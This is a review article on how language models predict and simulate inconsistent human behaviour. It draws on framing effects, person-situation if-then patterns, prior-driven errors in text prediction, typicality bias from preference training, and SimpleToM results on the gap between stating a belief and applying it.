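# How language models represent and reason about inconsistent and context-dependent human behaviour

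## Ways in which people act inconsistently, and what a model must track

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting what is likely to follow the words so far. Their training text includes an enormous amount of writing by and about people, so researchers have begun to use them to forecast people's choices, answer questionnaires on their behalf, and play characters in simulated settings. These tasks are difficult because people's behaviour varies, both between settings and within the same one. A man who is loud with his friends may say almost nothing at work, and a diner may order fish on Monday and steak on Thursday from the same menu.

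The word "inconsistent" covers at least five kinds of behaviour, and a model must track different things for each.

### Five kinds of inconsistency

People often answer the same question differently when it is repeated. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had participants choose between pairs of lotteries and paid them for one randomly chosen round, so any choice could count. When the same question came up three times, scattered among others, 90% of participants gave different answers. When the experimenters then asked questions three times in a row and told participants they were doing so, 71% still switched. Almost all the switching happened on hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better.

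In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) give three explanations for why people change their answers when the same question is repeated in a row. Their tastes may shift from moment to moment, they may have fixed tastes and make mistakes, or they may want a mixture, much as an investor spreads money over several funds. The repeated-question result favours the third explanation, since tastes and information should hardly change within a few seconds. So does the 2015 experiment, in which 29% of participants paid a small fee at least once to let a coin decide. Agranov and Ortoleva concede, however, that tastes which shift between consecutive questions would also fit their data. On any of these accounts, "she takes the safer lottery two times in three" may be a complete description of how a person chooses, and a model that returns one firm answer would miss that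 variation.

A context effect is a change in behaviour caused by the setting or wording when the options stay the same. In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth found that people liked ground beef more when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat", and that the effect shrank once they tasted the meat. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) gave a famous demonstration in *Choices, Values, and Frames*. They described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered two programmes against it. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the certain option. A separate group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths (400 for certain, or a one-third chance of none and a two-thirds chance of 600), and 78% chose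 the gamble. Respondents who answered both versions within a few minutes still contradicted themselves, and after rereading the problems they were puzzled but kept their answers.

Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) note in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* that later replications reliably found the framing effect, but at a smaller size than in the original study. Their own survey of 88,181 people in 47 countries, in the first months of the pandemic, found a larger effect than usual and considerable variation between countries. Researchers still disagree about whether the effect is a mistake, because "200 will be saved" may lead a reader to infer something about the other 400. A model therefore has to represent that wording affects choices, in which direction, and how strongly for the people in question.

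People's actions can also contradict their stated attitudes, as when someone tells a pollster that flying is ruining the climate and then books a flight for a weekend away. In 1931 the Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere began travelling across the United States with two Chinese companions, a journey retold in the comic strip *Attitudes vs. Actions* (Fetter-Vorm, 2017). Anti-Asian prejudice was widespread, yet only one of 251 hotels and restaurants turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to all of them to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and 118 of the 128 that replied said no.

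LaPiere's study is usually read as showing that attitudes don't govern behaviour. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, think this is a misreading. They define an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and place the gap between that tendency and whatever a questionnaire measures. The practical difficulty is the same on either reading. The letter asked about a category of guest, while the clerk at the desk faced particular travellers accompanied by a sociologist. A model that has learned from questionnaires has learned how people answer them, which may differ from how they act.

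What people say can also be inconsistent with what they mean or with other things they say. A woman who sees rain on the morning of her picnic and says "lovely weather" means the opposite, and her listeners understand her. A man who says he never lends money, then complains that his brother owes him fifty pounds, may be joking, lying or misspeaking, or he may have adopted the rule last week because of his brother. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that speakers fit their words to what they think their listeners know, which lets them communicate more than they literally say. To make sense of such remarks, a model must keep the literal content of a sentence separate from what its speaker believes.

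### Why variation across situations can be a pattern

The man who is loud with friends and silent at work shows a trait in one situation and not in another. For most of the twentieth century this troubled psychologists, who expected a sociable person to be sociable almost everywhere. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes an early surprising result from Theodore Newcomb, who in 1929 published daily records of how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Newcomb could tell very little about which boys would play alone from which boys talked most at meals.

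Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* reviewed decades of such results and argued that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong place. Many colleagues took it as an attack on the idea of personality. A long debate followed, known as the person–situation debate, over whether the individual or the circumstances explain more of what people do.

The most popular reply to Mischel was to average each person's behaviour over many situations, which reveals stable differences. Some people are more punctual or more sociable on the whole. Mischel never denied this, but he objected that averaging discards how a person's behaviour varies from one situation to another. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare it to studying climate and ignoring weather. It is useful to know that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles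 on average, but that isn't enough to predict the temperature on a particular day.

Suppose two people are equally aggressive on average (an example adapted from Mischel). One bullies his juniors and is charming to his superiors, while the other defies her superiors and is gentle with her juniors. If each of them does this week after week, the variation is as much a fact about them as the average is. An if-then pattern is a stable way in which one person's behaviour changes with the situation.

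To check whether real people have such patterns, Mischel and Shoda drew on a large study at another summer camp, a residential programme for children with behaviour problems. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded behaviour in five situations: when a peer teased the child or made a friendly approach, and when an adult gave praise, gave a warning or imposed a time-out. The researchers then scored each child against the average for all the children in that situation. Everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised, and this scoring removes that shared difference, leaving only the child's own departures from it. Finally, they split the occasions into two sets, drew up each child's five-situation profile from each set, and correlated the two profiles.

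The correlations averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk, whereas they should average zero if the departures were noise. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult warned him, but less aggressive than average when a peer approached him kindly. Another child was at his most aggressive when a peer approached him kindly, and not especially aggressive when an adult warned him.

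These numbers are well above zero but far enough below one that much of the variation remained unexplained. Some of the results are weak, and children in treatment for aggression may have unusually marked patterns of it. But later work on adults supports the same conclusion. Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions*, showed standard pictures and first-person videos to two samples, of 622 and 818 people, and found large individual differences in how people responded to the same situation. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* examined links between how people saw a situation and how they behaved. These links varied from person to person in 28 of 40 cases in the laboratory and in all 45 in daily life.

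These patterns are hard to predict from a personality test. Kuper and colleagues found that combinations of named traits and named features of situations accounted for very little of the variation. Describing someone as "extraverted and fairly disagreeable" gives a model only their average behaviour. To learn the pattern, the model probably has to see that person in several situations.

### How a language model comes to produce an answer

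Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model computes a probability for every token that might come next, the program picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats. In training, the model processes real documents, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable, without anyone having to label the text. To predict well what follows "he had promised to quit, but at the party he", a model must give some probability to his lighting a cigarette and some to his refusing one, so its internal numbers come to reflect something about how people backslide.

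A model with only this training continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of data, such as instructions paired with good responses. They also have people rate the model's outputs by how well they match the desired behaviour, and train it to produce the preferred kind more often. This shifts the target from likely text to preferred answers. If the model is asked what someone does when a cashier hands back too much change, raters may well prefer the answer that the person returns the money, even though some people keep it.

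Chain-of-thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It helps because the model predicts each token from the text before it, including what it has already written. A model that first writes "Maya was out of the room when the keys moved" can use that fact when it predicts where Maya will look. However, the steps are also predicted text, and they may not accurately describe the computation that led to the answer.

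A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, without the user having to ask for the steps. Keller and Eisenmann report that this improves performance on tasks involving logic and relations between things. Those tasks usually have one correct answer, whereas a question like "Which programme will this person choose?" can often be answered only with a probability. It is unclear how far skill at logical and relational tasks carries over to predicting people's choices.

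### Beliefs, desires and acts

People make most everyday predictions about others using theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to someone and use them to predict or explain what that person does. The standard test is the false-belief task, in which a character in a story holds a belief the reader knows to be false, and the reader is asked what the character thinks or does. For example, Maya puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, her brother moves them to a coat pocket, and the reader is asked where she will look. The belief has to be false because otherwise a child could pass just by pointing at the keys. According to Keller and Eisenmann, children develop theory of mind between the ages of about four and six.

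Saying that Maya thinks the keys are in the drawer requires explicit theory of mind, the ability to say correctly what a person believes, knows or wants. Saying that she will open the drawer requires applied theory of mind, the ability to use that belief, knowledge or desire to predict or judge what the person does. Adults go from the first to the second so easily that they hardly notice doing it.

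Forward modelling predicts an act from a person's beliefs, desires and situation, while inverse modelling infers beliefs or desires from an act. Inverse modelling usually gives a less certain answer, because many states of mind can lead to the same act. If Maya goes straight to the coat, she may have seen her brother move the keys there, or she may want her gloves.

Inconsistent behaviour can help an observer infer someone's motives. A colleague who is curt with an assistant might be tired, and one who is charming to a director might be charming with everyone. When the same man does both every week, an observer starts to suspect ambition. Mendoza-Denton and Mischel, in *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception*, found that people used someone's stable if-then pattern to infer motives, and judged the person's character partly through those motives.

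### Three jobs for a model

Studies of language models and human behaviour often conflate three tasks. The first is to predict what people will do, such as what share of a group will choose the certain programme in the disease problem. The second is to answer as a particular person would. For this, the model may have only a persona, which is a description of a person to imitate, or it may have extensive data about one real person, in which case it is called a digital twin. The third is to choose in its own voice, as when someone asks the model which programme it would pick.

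Forecasting a group is different from imitating its members. Suppose a model knows only that 72% of respondents chose the certain option. If it picks that option for every respondent, it is right about 72% of individuals but wrongly depicts the group as unanimous. If it instead picks the certain option at random 72% of the time, it gets the group right, but the expected share of correct individual answers falls to about 60% (0.72 × 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.28). A model can therefore forecast the total perfectly without knowing who chose what. Similarly, a model that imitates someone well in one setting may not have learned the if-then pattern needed to imitate them in another.

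Models behave differently again when they answer as themselves. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and 100 people on steering a drone, sorting patients by urgency and allocating investments. In each task, the model or person first rated the risk and then chose how boldly to act. In trials with similar risk ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common choice 99.7% of the time, and Grok 4 did so 80.3% of the time. GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 fell in between. The models covered a narrower range of risk attitudes than the people did.

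Sun and colleagues also conclude that most of the models keep their relative boldness from task to task, which holds for five of the six. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. The ranking agrees perfectly across tasks only when Grok 4 is left out, which is a large omission from a set of six. Grok 4 might have something like an if-then pattern of its own, although its choices were also the least steady. The results describe only how these models choose, so Sonnet 4.5 could be this steady and still forecast the 100 people badly, or forecast them well while choosing nothing like them.

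## Why a text predictor may give the likely answer

Language models learn from text in which most people do the usual thing. When a story describes someone who does otherwise, a model may still answer with the usual act. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which attribute this to different stages of training and predict different mistakes. Others argue that a model can't predict human writing well without some grasp of the people who wrote it. If so, the likely answer will often be the same one the model would give if it understood the person.

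### The pull of the prior

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) trace a language model's quirks to the task it learned, which is predicting internet text (technically, "autoregression"). That training should still affect the model when someone uses it for counting or code-breaking, just as human backs ache partly because our spines evolved for life on four legs. McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out what the effects should be.

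Write P(answer | story) for the probability of an answer given a story. The probability that the story and the answer both occur is P(answer | story) × P(story), and it is also P(story | answer) × P(answer). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(story) gives

P(answer | story) = P(story | answer) × P(answer) / P(story)

P(story) is the same for every candidate answer, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The ranking depends on the prior, P(answer), which is how probable the answer is before considering the story, and the likelihood, P(story | answer), which is how probable the story is if that answer is true.

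Suppose it is raining as Daniel leaves for work. In 95% of such stories the character takes his umbrella, and in 5% he leaves it behind. Daniel is also late and has a hood, and details like these are ten times as common in stories where the character leaves the umbrella behind. Taking it then has a weight of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and leaving it has a weight of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the probability that Daniel takes it is still 0.95/1.45, or about 66%. The two acts would be equally likely if the details were 19 times as common in those stories, and at 100 times the probability that he takes it would fall to 0.95/5.95, or about 16%.

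If these numbers are right, 66% is the correct answer. Anyone who predicts an umbrella will be wrong on about a third of such mornings, and nobody with the same information could do better. So a model may reason well and still wrongly predict what an unusual person does.

If Daniel's only umbrella in the story is at the office, he can't take it from home. The likelihood of the story given that he does is zero, so the probability that he takes it should be zero whatever the prior. McCoy and colleagues argue that the prior still affects a model's answer, because the model's estimate of the likelihood is never perfect. If the model treats the sentence about the office as only 10-to-1 evidence against his taking the umbrella, a prior of 0.95 still gives this impossible act a probability of 66%. They don't claim that a model computes a prior and a likelihood, only that its behaviour should look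 as if it did.

*Why think step by step?* (2023) supports this in a more artificial setting. It trained language models on data whose true probabilities the researchers knew. When two variables had often appeared together in training, the models estimated one from the other almost perfectly. The worse models were at this after training on a given dataset, the closer their estimates came to the overall frequency of the variable they were estimating, as if they hadn't been given the other one.

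### Ciphers, counting and reasoning models

McCoy and colleagues tested the idea on tasks with one right answer, where the prior should make no difference. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar result for counting the letters in a list. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

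Some of the models' mistakes replaced the right answer with more likely text. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), a later version of the study, tested ordinary sentences in which one word had been changed to an unlikely one before encoding. One message said that some names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded it as "changed for security reasons". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made this kind of correction more often than they gave the right answer. With rarely used ciphers, GPT-4 sometimes produced a famous quotation. It turned a sentence about a university professor into "To be or not to be", which is roughly what one would expect if the model got no information from the input and relied on the prior.

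The 2024 version also covered Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and found the effect of answer probability in nearly every test where a model could do the task at all. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its scores but didn't remove the effect. McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable answers are harder for models to produce, not impossible. They didn't give people the same tasks, but they note that people also find probable sentences easier to process, and suspect that the effect is weaker in people.

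These models are now outdated. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote more hidden reasoning before improbable answers. The earlier models had done worse on rare tasks than on common ones. This gap had mostly disappeared in o1-preview, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the same letter.

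*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on the o1 study to conclude that reasoning models do much better on such tasks but remain sensitive to the probability of the output. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at easy but tedious tasks once these became difficult enough, but it did not test the effect of answer probability. The direction of the effect is therefore well established for models up to late 2024, but its size in current models is uncertain. Cipher tasks also differ greatly from questions about people. A cipher has an exact rule, whereas Daniel's story depends on ordinary knowledge about umbrellas and offices, which training text covers far better. Tests with altered stories are more relevant here.

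### Defining a concept without being able to use it

A model might also go wrong because it can state an idea but can't use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme, but then failed to write one. When asked, it recognised that its own words didn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme would be unlikely to make that mistake.

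The paper argues that exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the conceivable ways, and do so consistently. A student who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a couple of questions will expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must have the right concept. A model has Potemkin understanding (named after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great) if it answers the keystone correctly but still applies the concept wrongly elsewhere. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

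To measure how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at writing an example, 40% at editing one, and a little over a quarter of the time at judging whether something was an example. Guessing would fail half the time on the judging task.

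Eleven of the concepts were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, in which someone persists with a project because of what they have already put into it. For these, the models read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In one post, a 19-year-old man worried because his girlfriend kept her phone turned away from him. One question was whether he showed naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that others have selfish or hidden motives. Three psychologists judged each case, and their majority view counted as correct. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 were wrong in 31% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL in 41%.

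These figures are hard to interpret. Reasonable people could disagree about the worried boyfriend. To show that the tasks weren't too hard, Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people wouldn't make, rather than people's scores on the same tasks. The models also did better at writing about biases than at spotting them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors when it invented examples of biases or added a line to a post to introduce or remove one, although each of these tasks had only about 11 items per model.

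Another test checked whether models agreed with themselves. Each model wrote examples and non-examples of a concept, then judged them in a separate conversation. On the psychological biases, GPT-4o contradicted itself 19% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22%, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 never did. Yet R1 was among the worst at matching the psychologists on real posts. It seems to have a stable idea of the biases that differs from the experts', rather than a mere appearance of understanding, although its own textbook examples are also easier to judge than a stranger's post. The reasoning models were less consistent in a broader test, where models wrote new exam questions, produced right and subtly wrong answers, and graded them. The grade differed from the intended one a third of the time for o3-mini and a quarter of the time for R1.

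*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) accepts the evidence but rejects the name. It argues that a model that explains a rhyme scheme and spots the error in its own poem has two real abilities but lacks the connection between them. Explaining, doing and correcting usually go together in people, so one is fair evidence for the others, but it isn't in models. This description seems better, and it also applies to theory of mind. A model could correctly state what Daniel believes about his umbrella (explicit theory of mind) but fail to use that belief when predicting what he will do (applied theory of mind).

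### Raters who prefer the familiar

Training on human preferences may also push a model toward the likely answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that people who rate a model's responses like familiar text for its own sake. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt, with equal correctness ratings within each pair, and measured how probable each response was according to a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no bias toward typical text.

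A short calculation shows what this does to a model. Suppose the reward for a response is its real usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Preference training raises the reward but also penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with a strength β. The best compromise gives each response a probability proportional to

(base-model probability)^γ × exp(usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

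If α is above zero, γ is above 1, and probability shifts from rare responses to common ones among those that are equally useful. In the disease problem, 72% of respondents chose the certain programme. If a base model had learned that split exactly and raters thought both answers equally useful, the finished model would choose the certain programme 87% of the time with a γ of 2 and 99% of the time with a γ of 5, making a divided group look nearly unanimous.

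*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the narrowing to the penalty term, which it says makes models overweight majority opinions. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that the narrowing happens during preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites supporting work by Liu, in which fine-tuning on example responses kept a model's answers varied and preference training narrowed them. After preference training, the answers all meant the same thing for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. That may be welcome for factual questions, but it is a defect when a model is asked what various people would do.

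A model that gives the same answer every time may still contain a fair picture of how people differ, which asking for a single answer doesn't reveal. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking a model for several responses together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. It also made simulated people behave more like real ones in conversations about donating to charity. The tests included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

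### What people leave out of their writing

Edited writing may contain too few of the lapses and careless choices of ordinary life, because people tidy up what they publish and usually give a reason when they describe a decision. A model trained on it would then start with too high a prior for the sensible act, and even a modest error in the prior could matter. In the example of Daniel and his hood, lowering the prior from 0.95 to 0.80 cuts the probability that he takes the umbrella from 66% to 29%. This skew could help explain why some models predict more rational choices than people make.

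Little evidence supports this suggestion, and some evidence counts against it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large training corpora often contain many factual errors, which models reproduce. Later training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. If finished models seem too sensible, that later training could be the cause. But false statements are different from bad decisions, and a corpus could contain many false statements but few examples of bad decisions. Writing also favours unusual behaviour. For example, newspapers report on the diner who ran off without paying but not on the thousands who paid.

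### The case that prediction requires understanding

Nothing so far shows that a text predictor must choose between the likely answer and the one that follows from understanding the story. Bayes' rule combines a prior with a likelihood, and understanding of the story enters through the likelihood. Ku and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Embers of Autoregression*, make this argument alongside their report of the counting errors. They write that to predict the next word accurately, a model must make implicit inferences about the events the words describe, as well as about which words go together.

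They also argue more formally that a perfect predictor needs to retain only what bears on what comes next. For some kinds of data, it needs only the probabilities of the possible causes. The causes of a piece of writing include its writer, who has beliefs and desires. Suppose a woman writes in her diary on Monday that she will resign, and on Tuesday that her boss was unexpectedly kind. A model that has inferred how much she wants to be liked will predict Wednesday's entry better than one that has learned only which words tend to follow "resign".

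Training also penalises a model for relying on the prior when the story is decisive. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. If the story has settled that Daniel goes without his umbrella, and the model gives that only 34%, the penalty is about 1.5 bits, while a model that had followed the story would incur almost none. Novels, court reports and advice columns contain many people who act out of character, and every such passage trains the model to use what it has read about the person. On this view, the most probable continuation of a story about an unusual person is the unusual act.

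Some evidence suggests that text prediction can produce this kind of knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2021 finding that models trained only on text arrange colour words much as people perceive colours. It also discusses models that learn in training that A is B but then fail to answer that B is A. They have no trouble when both facts are in the prompt, so the failure comes from how they store facts rather than an inability to grasp the relation. This is encouraging for stories about people, since the decisive detail is usually in the prompt. Ku and colleagues add that a wrong answer may reflect the question's phrasing rather than a missing ability.

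The argument is strongest for situations that people often write about. If a kind of decisive detail appears in only one passage in a million, a model that ignores it has almost the same average penalty as one that uses it, so training may never teach the model to use it. This fits *Why think step by step?*, which found that models were accurate about combinations they had often seen and relied on overall frequencies when they couldn't work out the relation. The argument also concerns how people write, which can differ from how they act, as in LaPiere's study of hotels. It applies most directly to base models, because later preference training rewards something other than accurate prediction.

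### How to tell the explanations apart

Several of these accounts could explain a single wrong answer. If a model writes that Daniel is carrying an umbrella he left at the office, it may have given that detail too little weight, or it may have represented the detail correctly but failed to connect it with what he does next. Experiments can separate these two explanations by changing one thing at a time.

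If the prior causes the mistakes, they should lean towards the typical act and become rarer when the right answer is typical, even if the story is no clearer. If the model fails to connect its abilities, mistakes should appear when it has to use a belief it has just stated correctly, and they needn't lean towards the typical act. If preference training is the cause, the finished model should differ from the base model, and asking for probabilities should partly undo the effect. A skew in the training text would already affect the base model.

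A model that has understood the story should change its answer when a small edit reverses what the character knows or can do, and keep its answer when an edit changes the wording but not the situation. A test needs both kinds of edit, because a model could pass the first kind without understanding the story, by changing its answer after every edit.

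## Story tests that go from a belief to an act

If a model can state a person's belief but can't use it, the failure should appear when the model answers several questions about that person. Researchers have used two-sentence stories, small artificial worlds, games and household tasks to check whether models' answers are consistent with each other.

### Mary and the mouldy chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built a test from 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one of them, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions, each with two options:

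- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- She paid. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The question about whether the shopper is aware of the mould tests explicit theory of mind, while the questions that ask the model to predict and judge the shopper's act test applied theory of mind. Judging the act takes one more step than predicting it, because whether it was reasonable to pay depends on what one would expect of a shopper who doesn't know about the mould.

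The stories never state that the main character is unaware of the hidden fact, so a model can't pass by matching phrases such as "doesn't notice". It has to use the fact that nobody can see through a Pringles can, for example. Other stories involve a hidden flaw in a second-hand item, or a pupil who cheats in an exam on another floor. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that passed every check by three crowdworkers.

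The latest version of the study, from 2026, covers 21 models. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether the act was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
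| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The newest model in the study, the August 2025 version of GPT-5, was almost always right about what the character knew, but it was wrong about more than a third of the acts and 60% of the judgments. Reasoning models did better than most others, though o1 did much worse than the earlier o1-preview. Gu and colleagues also gave 50 of the stories to people, whose accuracy dropped much less from one question to the next.

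### Scores far below chance

A model that guessed whether Mary acted reasonably would be right about half the time, and over 1,147 such questions its score would rarely be more than three points from 50%. Llama 3.1 405B scored 10%, so something about the stories or the questions must be leading it towards the wrong option.

The wrong options fit what the reader knows. A shopper who knew about the mould would report it, and it would be unreasonable of her to pay. So the model may be answering from what the story says about the can rather than from what Mary knows. This differs from the pull towards the usual act, which would favour paying, because shoppers pay for their chips far more often than they report mould. The model could still be following the usual course of a story. When a story opens with mouldy chips, someone normally finds them, and a model trained on stories may have learned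 to predict that. Gu and colleagues didn't test this idea.

A bias towards negative answers could also explain this result. Every main character in the test is unaware of the hidden fact, so the right answer is always "no" to the question about awareness and always "reasonable" to the question about the act. A model that favoured negative answers whatever the story would do very well on the first question and very badly on the second, without considering Mary at all. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of the judgment question, including whether it was wrong of the character to act as she did, and the three strong models they tested never scored above 30%. This counts against a simple preference for "no", which would have been correct under that wording, but it doesn't rule out a preference for blaming people whenever a story contains something nasty.

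Stories in which Mary knows about the mould and pays anyway would help to settle this. Gu and colleagues left them out because, when a character's belief is true, a right answer doesn't show whether the model used the belief or the facts. That is a good reason not to use these stories alone, but pairing each with a matched story in which Mary doesn't know about the mould would show whether the model's answer changes with what she knows.

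Scores also varied a lot with the kind of story. Models predicted acts best in stories about health products, such as one in which a sports therapist knows that a cream contains a banned substance but praises it to an athlete to earn a commission. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training has made models more sensitive to medical topics. A simpler explanation may be that this story states outright that one person is withholding what they know from another, which leaves the model less to infer. Even in this story, models that correctly predicted the athlete's purchase tended to call it unreasonable.

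### Reminders and worked examples

The most effective single aid to prediction that Gu and colleagues tested was to put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt before asking what the character would do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on acts rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and GPT-4o's from 49.5% to 82.8%. Accuracy on judgments improved less evenly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o's reached only 42.2% and Llama 3.1 405B's 25.8%.

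Asking the models to think step by step helped less, and all three still scored below 40% on judgments. One of GPT-4o's mistakes shows why. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o noted the dangerous snake, reasoned that the neighbour would mainly be concerned about safety, and concluded that he or she would call animal control instead of offering to help. It did not consider whether the neighbour knew about the snake. When the prompt also told GPT-4o to think about what each person was aware of, its accuracy on judgments rose from 39.2% to 86.7%. With this instruction and the reminder together, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 97.1% over the three questions.

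One would expect this if chain-of-thought helps mainly by putting the decisive fact into the text. The reminder only repeated what the model had already said, but it signalled that the character's awareness mattered. In real use, there may be no one to give that signal.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, studied such aids more closely in October 2026. They define the gap as

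gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

On the SimpleToM stories, Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on the question about mental states and 28.9% on the question about behaviour. Its average over all three questions was 51.5%, which looks like guessing, even though the model was nearly perfect on one question and did very badly on the other two.

Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Saxena and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model very briefly before each question, using an answered question from the same family of stories. Fine-tuning alone brought accuracy to 37.1%, and adding the reminder brought it to 69.7%. When they instead put the answered question in the prompt as a worked example, accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 66.0%, but accuracy at recognising that the behaviour was reasonable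 fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. A better understanding of the characters should have improved both.

The figures also depend on how they are measured. For a version of the same model, Gu and colleagues found 88.1% on mental states, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgments. Saxena and colleagues' figures may differ because they compared the probabilities the model gave to the candidate answers, whereas Gu and colleagues had it write its choice. The two studies differ by 28 points on judgments, so little can be concluded from the exact size of any one gap.

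### Missing capacity or unused competence

Saxena and colleagues set out two hypotheses. A model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an act (missing capacity), or it may have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it consistently in ordinary use (unused competence). The first problem requires a better model, and the second requires better ways of drawing out what the model can already do.

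The effect of the reminder is the best evidence that a model can have an ability it doesn't use. The reminder more than doubled Llama's accuracy on behaviour without any change to the model itself. Similarly, the models in the rhyme-scheme example could define a scheme, fail to follow it, and then spot the mistake.

Saxena and colleagues conclude more narrowly that ordinary testing understates what the models can achieve. An aid may supply part of what the model lacked. A worked example, for instance, can hint at which sort of answer tends to be right. But a model that fails with every aid the researchers tried might still succeed with another, so its failure can't prove that it lacks the capacity.

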